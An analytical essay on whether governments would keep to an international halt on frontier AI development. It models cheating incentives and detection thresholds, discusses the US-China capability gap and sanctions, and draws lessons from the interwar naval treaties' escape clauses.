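Even if no company hides its best model and the restrictions begin on time, each government has to keep deciding whether to obey them. It signed when a halt was a distant possibility, and its situation has since changed.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) described it as one reason states fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. For example, two states share a disputed territory equally, but one will be much stronger in five years. The rising state can promise not to demand more then, but nothing will hold it to the promise, so the other state may prefer to fight now. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause the problem, because the rising state cannot concede enough today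 to make up for what it will be able to take later.

A capability trigger requires restraint during this kind of shift. The restrictions begin because somebody has a system that can, say, complete eight of the ten research projects. Its owner could use it to build a better one within months, so the gain from continuing looks larger than at any time since the agreement was signed.

The usual reply is that the shared danger is also clearest when restrictions begin. That helps keep states in the agreement only if they do share the danger, as they would with loss of control. Evidence that the next system would be a powerful weapon gives a government a new reason to want it.

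### When cheating pays

A simple condition puts these pressures together. A state complies if:

V ≥ (1 − q)G − qP

- V is the value of complying.
- G is the gain from cheating that nobody detects in time.
- P is the penalty if others do detect it in time.
- q is the chance that they do, where "in time" means before the cheat has the system it wanted.

Solving for q gives the chance of detection that inspectors need:

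q ≥ (G − V) ÷ (G + P)

With V = 10, G = 100 and P = 40, q must be at least 90 ÷ 140 ≈ 64%. If the trigger makes the prize look three times as large, so that G = 300, q must be at least about 85%. The share of violations that inspectors can miss therefore falls from 36% to 15%. To bring the required q back down to 64% through punishment alone, the parties would have to raise P from 40 to about 151.

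Gan derives the same kind of condition from a more detailed game. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating is worth 3.2, and a cheat that inspectors catch falls back into an open race worth 1.0. The required chance of detection is:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

The required chance of detection is much lower in Gan's game because cheating there gains a state only about a quarter more than complying, rather than ten times as much. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, so neither can be used to set a standard for inspections. Even if a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding.

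The condition leaves out the possibility that winning the race harms the winner. Suppose that a successful cheat has a chance h of losing control of its new system, at a cost of 1,000. Its expected gain is then:

300 × (1 − h) − 1,000 × h

| Chance of losing control | Expected gain | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 85% |
| 5% | 235 | 82% |
| 10% | 170 | 76% |
| 20% | 40 | 38% |
| 25% | −25 | None |

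A risk of 5% or 10% hardly changes the result, but above about 22% a state would comply without any inspectors. A trigger that badly frightens governments can therefore greatly reduce the need for verification. But each government must also believe that the danger applies to its own project, and officials may easily assume that their engineers are more careful than the rival's.

V also depends on what a state believes its rival is doing. Wagman points out that if Beijing held back its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, in which case complying would be worth −100 to it. The value of complying falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the required q rises from 64% to 72% if nothing else changes. Suspicion alone can therefore undo some of the benefit of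 good inspections.

The condition also treats a government as one person making one choice. In practice, a ministry or company might cheat without the leader's approval. A government that expects to deal with the same rival for decades may care more about its reputation than about any single penalty. Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply, because the material penalties would be minor. But reputation matters most to a state that still gains from trading with others, and a country with very advanced AI might not need to trade.

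### The leader and the follower

According to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reported in 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. That figure compares open and closed models rather than the two countries, although the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

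The difference in hardware is much larger. About 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

A halt preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader gains more than the follower from complying. But the leader also has less work left to do if it cheats, so inspectors have less time to catch it. The next table uses invented values for V and assumes that G is 100, P is 40 and inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project.

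| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value of complying | 20 | 2 |
| Detection needed | 57% | 70% |
| Time the secret project takes | 4 months | 12 months |
| Chance of detection in that time | 34% | 72% |

The follower is barely deterred, and the leader is not, even though it has more to lose. Inspectors would need a 19% chance of success each month to deter the leader. The follower's 12 months come from Gan's scenario, while the leader's four months are only an assumption. Still, the example gives Chinese officials a good reason to demand inspections in the United States at least as thorough as those in China. American debate tends to focus on the opposite problem.

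The 12 months the follower needs to catch up would also shrink as the pause continues. In Gan's model, both countries freeze their AI models but keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. The follower needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. If the project has a 10% chance of being detected each month, the chance of detecting it before the follower catches up falls from 72% at the start of the pause to 60% after one year and 45% after two.

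Inspectors could make up for this by working harder, but somebody has to pay them. In Gan's main example of a 36-month pause, the monitoring needed after about 19 months costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. The date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last about 32 months.
- If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work even on the first day.
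- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to about 11 months.
- If both countries also verify that they are doing equal safety research, which makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, the limit rises to about 25 months.

A cap on new chips would also slow the clock, if the two sides could agree on one.

It is also uncertain whether a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models would persist during a slowdown. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If American developers paused, Chinese developers would have less and less new material to copy. An American pause is therefore safer than the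 gap suggests if most Chinese progress is derived, but riskier if most of it is home-grown. Estimates of the current gap do not show how much of that progress is derived.

### Permanent second place

In an October 2026 article, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib claimed that China will not accept permanent second place, and concluded that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. They argued that a freeze is a bad deal for China if it might otherwise catch up in an open race, but looks better if Washington would otherwise restrict what China can buy, sell or build.

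The first half of this argument is persuasive. In Gan's model, the two countries expect equal control over the future, even though one is ahead. If the leader instead expects 60%, the detection needed to deter the follower rises from 32% to 43%, and the agreement can last only about three months instead of 19. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange in Beijing that also supports it. When the writer said that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination, a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

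One of several objections to the second half is that Washington may not be willing to carry out the threat. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was already changing American policy. In its account, the Trump administration had given China access to advanced chips for little in return, and China did not even want them. García Herrero's *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that the September 2026 summit extended a trade truce by two months. A president who wants to keep that truce cannot easily threaten to break it over AI.

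China can also retaliate. In 2025 its internet regulator told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and American farmers missed out on billions of dollars in soybean sales during stalled trade talks, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* recounts. A narrower threat aimed at semiconductors would suit the United States better. Epoch found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But trade data in the same newsletter suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, so China can evade some of this pressure.

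The United States already restricts much of the chip trade with China, and restrictions that stay in force whatever China does give it no reason to comply. Washington would have to offer to lift some of them in return for compliance and threaten to restore them after a violation. China would then have to worry that a later president could restore them even if China complied.

Pressure might even create the race it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may not be racing now, but might feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely believed. An American threat would also give Chinese experts who already regard pacing as containment more reason to think so.

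The leader could instead make second place less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses international relations theory to examine how the United States could reassure rivals about what it would do with powerful AI. It focuses on the government rather than companies because the military or another part of the state would presumably carry out any hostile action. In the compliance condition, credible reassurance raises the follower's V. This helps even when inspectors are unlikely to catch a cheat, whereas a threat raises P and so works only when detection is likely. However, promises about how to use a lead are harder to trust when the state making them is growing stronger.

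A threat seems more useful for getting China to sign than for keeping it in the agreement. The threat would weaken as China learned to make better chips, and a government that had signed only under pressure would probably be waiting for that to happen.

### Benefits, chips, sanctions and force

Shared benefits might appear to work better than penalties, because they raise the value of complying. But a state that cheats in secret continues to collect them. If the parties pay each complying state a benefit b, both V and G rise by b, and the condition becomes:

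q ≥ (G − V) ÷ (G + b + P)

A benefit of 20 that the state loses if inspectors catch it cheating therefore lowers the required chance of detection from 64% to 56%, the same as a further penalty of 20 would. The givers must provide the benefit even if every state complies, whereas a penalty that deters everyone is never imposed. But the benefit also gives a reluctant state a reason to join, and stopping a payment is easier than starting a trade war.

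| Incentive | What a cheat would lose | Cost to the other parties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits, such as money or older models | Future payments and access | They pay even if nobody cheats | Does little to restrain the country that provides them |
| Access to chips | Future deliveries | Little, since they sell the chips | Helps the buyer cheat faster |
| Sanctions | Trade and finance | Lost trade, if they impose them | The target can retaliate or find other suppliers |
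| Threat of force | Data centres, or much more | War | Hard to believe against a nuclear power |

Chips are the most doubtful reward because they could cut the follower's catch-up time in Gan's scenario to as little as 4.4 months. If inspectors had a 10% chance of detecting cheating each month, that would lower their chance of catching it in time from 72% to 37%. Instead of supplying chips, the parties could reward a country with paid access to a monitored data centre abroad, or with access to finished models.

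Sanctions are most convincing when they are written out in advance and return automatically, as with snapback, or when they apply to outsiders too, as under the Montreal Protocol. They are still weak against the largest economies, because countries that imposed sanctions on China or the United States might suffer nearly as much as the target.

Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical 2026 in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the United States accepts an agreement in which China mostly inspects American facilities, and the United States may also give China older models or a share of its economic growth. This is one of the few scenarios that put pressure on the leading state, and it combines a very large penalty with benefits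 for the state that is behind.

The size of a threatened penalty matters less than the chance that anyone will impose it. If a war would do the violator 1,000 units of harm but it thinks there is only a 3% chance of one, the threat counts as a penalty of 30, which is less than a guaranteed sanction of 40. A government could make the threat more believable by moving forces or setting deadlines, but it would then risk a war over a mistaken report of a violation.

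Finke mentions a stronger arrangement that does not yet exist, in which the parties would collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any party could halt a violator's development by withholding its key. This penalty would be quick and would do little harm to the parties imposing it. But it would also let any party shut down a rival's industry on a pretext, and it would not affect chips that a violator had kept outside the system.

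### Battleships with an escape clause

The interwar naval treaties included a different remedy, a right to exceed the limits if another state did. They also test the claim about second place. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japan accepted this partly because both countries promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. According to Military Wiki, Japan asked for parity at the London conference of 1935 and left when the others refused. Japan therefore tolerated second place for more than a decade in return for a promise that made it safer, but would not accept it indefinitely.

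The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. Under Article 21, if one of the three limited countries decided that new construction by an outside power materially affected its security, it could exceed its limits without the other two's approval. It had to tell them how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and they could then increase the same type of ship in proportion.

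Of the main naval powers, only the United States, Britain and France were still taking part by the time of the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty dropped limits on the total size of each fleet, capped the size of individual ships and their guns, and included several escape clauses.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 21, 1930 | A party judges that an outsider's construction affects its security | It exceeds its tonnage limit, and the others may do so in proportion |
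| Battleship guns, 1936 | A power that signed at Washington does not accept the rule by 1 April 1937 | The limit rises from 14 to 16 inches |
| Cruisers, 1936 | A party judges that other cruiser construction affects its security | It may build up to 10,000 tons instead of 8,000, and so may the others |
| Battleship size, 1936 | An outsider builds ships above the limits | Parties may exceed 35,000 tons |
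| War, 1936 | A party is at war | It may suspend any or all of its obligations |

Japan refused the gun limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain benefited less from the change than the United States, because it needed ships quickly and had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships. The United States was building later and could switch to 16-inch guns.

In 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building battleships larger than 35,000 tons. They asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan declined. In June, still not knowing how large the Japanese ships were, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun the battleship Yamato the previous November, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, far above the new limit.

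### Does a right to match help?

The naval clauses probably prolonged cooperation among the states that stayed. Without a way to respond to Japan, the United States would have had to accept weaker ships or leave the treaty. The clauses let the three remaining powers keep a common limit and tell each other what they were building. But the limits loosened each time Japan ignored them, and they did nothing to slow Japan down. Japan was also outside the treaty by then, so these cases provide little evidence of how a right to match would work against a party that cheats.

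In Gan's game, the leader punishes cheating by matching it. If inspectors catch the follower cheating, the leader restarts its own programme and the follower loses most of its gain. This threat has an advantage over sanctions because the leader prefers to carry it out. Restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader, while waiting as the follower advances is worth 0.6.

The leader's threat to restart the race fails if racing is too dangerous. In the more alarming version of Gan's scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than restart, and a follower that understood this would not be deterred. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can work only from then until about month ten. When Gan assumes a 28% chance of catastrophe instead, the leader would restart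 at any time, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the naval clauses. Battleships are no more likely to sink by accident when two navies both have 45,000-ton ships than when both have 35,000-ton ones, but a second dangerous AI system adds to the risk from the first. Matching also has to be fast. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 15 months instead of 19 if restarting takes one month, and about 11 if it takes two.

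A state that wanted to leave would also be tempted to misuse a right to match. Under Article 21 each party judged its own security needs, so an AI power with the same right could exaggerate the threat from a small foreign project and lawfully resume training. Its rivals would follow, and within weeks no state would be restricted, even though none had formally withdrawn.

Drafters could keep the right but narrow it. The 1936 cruiser rule is a better precedent than Article 21 because it fixed in advance how far a state could go. For example, if the limit on training were 10^25 operations and the deciding body found that someone had trained a model with 3 × 10^25, the other parties could train with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only until the violator gave up the model. It might be better still for them to withhold chips, stop sharing benefits, or build more data centres without using them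 for frontier training. These responses reduce the violator's advantage without creating another dangerous system.

If a weaker state modestly violated an agreement, a narrow right to match the violation would probably help keep the agreement stable. If the United States or China were building far beyond the limit, the other would almost certainly respond even if the agreement didn't allow it, and a written right would mainly affect how openly it responded.

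### States outside the agreement

The naval powers' greatest difficulty was a state outside the treaty, and an AI agreement might leave many states outside. García Herrero complains that the United States and China have left everyone else, including Europe, out of the conversation. If 72% of recent computing power is in the United States and 10% is in China, about 18% is elsewhere, nearly twice China's share. Much of that 18% probably belongs to American companies, which an agreement could still bind, but the host governments control the buildings and the electricity.

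An outsider could start from the best open-weight model and copy what it could from the frontier models whose development the agreement had paused. It would advance quickly at first and more slowly as it caught up, because it would then have nobody left to copy. This would give the parties some time, though less if they kept making more chips and selling them freely. An outsider could also invite companies and researchers barred from doing this work in their own countries, or rent out its data centres.

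Few states outside the agreement would have the money to race on their own. Many might still stay out to earn money from those who wanted to race, much as some countries register ships or companies that would face stricter rules elsewhere. The parties would therefore have to restrict what their own citizens and companies did abroad, as well as what outsiders could buy.

Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The most valuable members would be states that make chips or the machines for producing them, since a country outside the agreement that could buy neither would be limited to those it already had. These states would lose sales under a halt, so the United States and China might have to pay them to join or give them a real share in decisions. Japan's departure from the naval treaties in 1936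 suggests that a vote alone may not satisfy a country that expects the rules to keep it behind.
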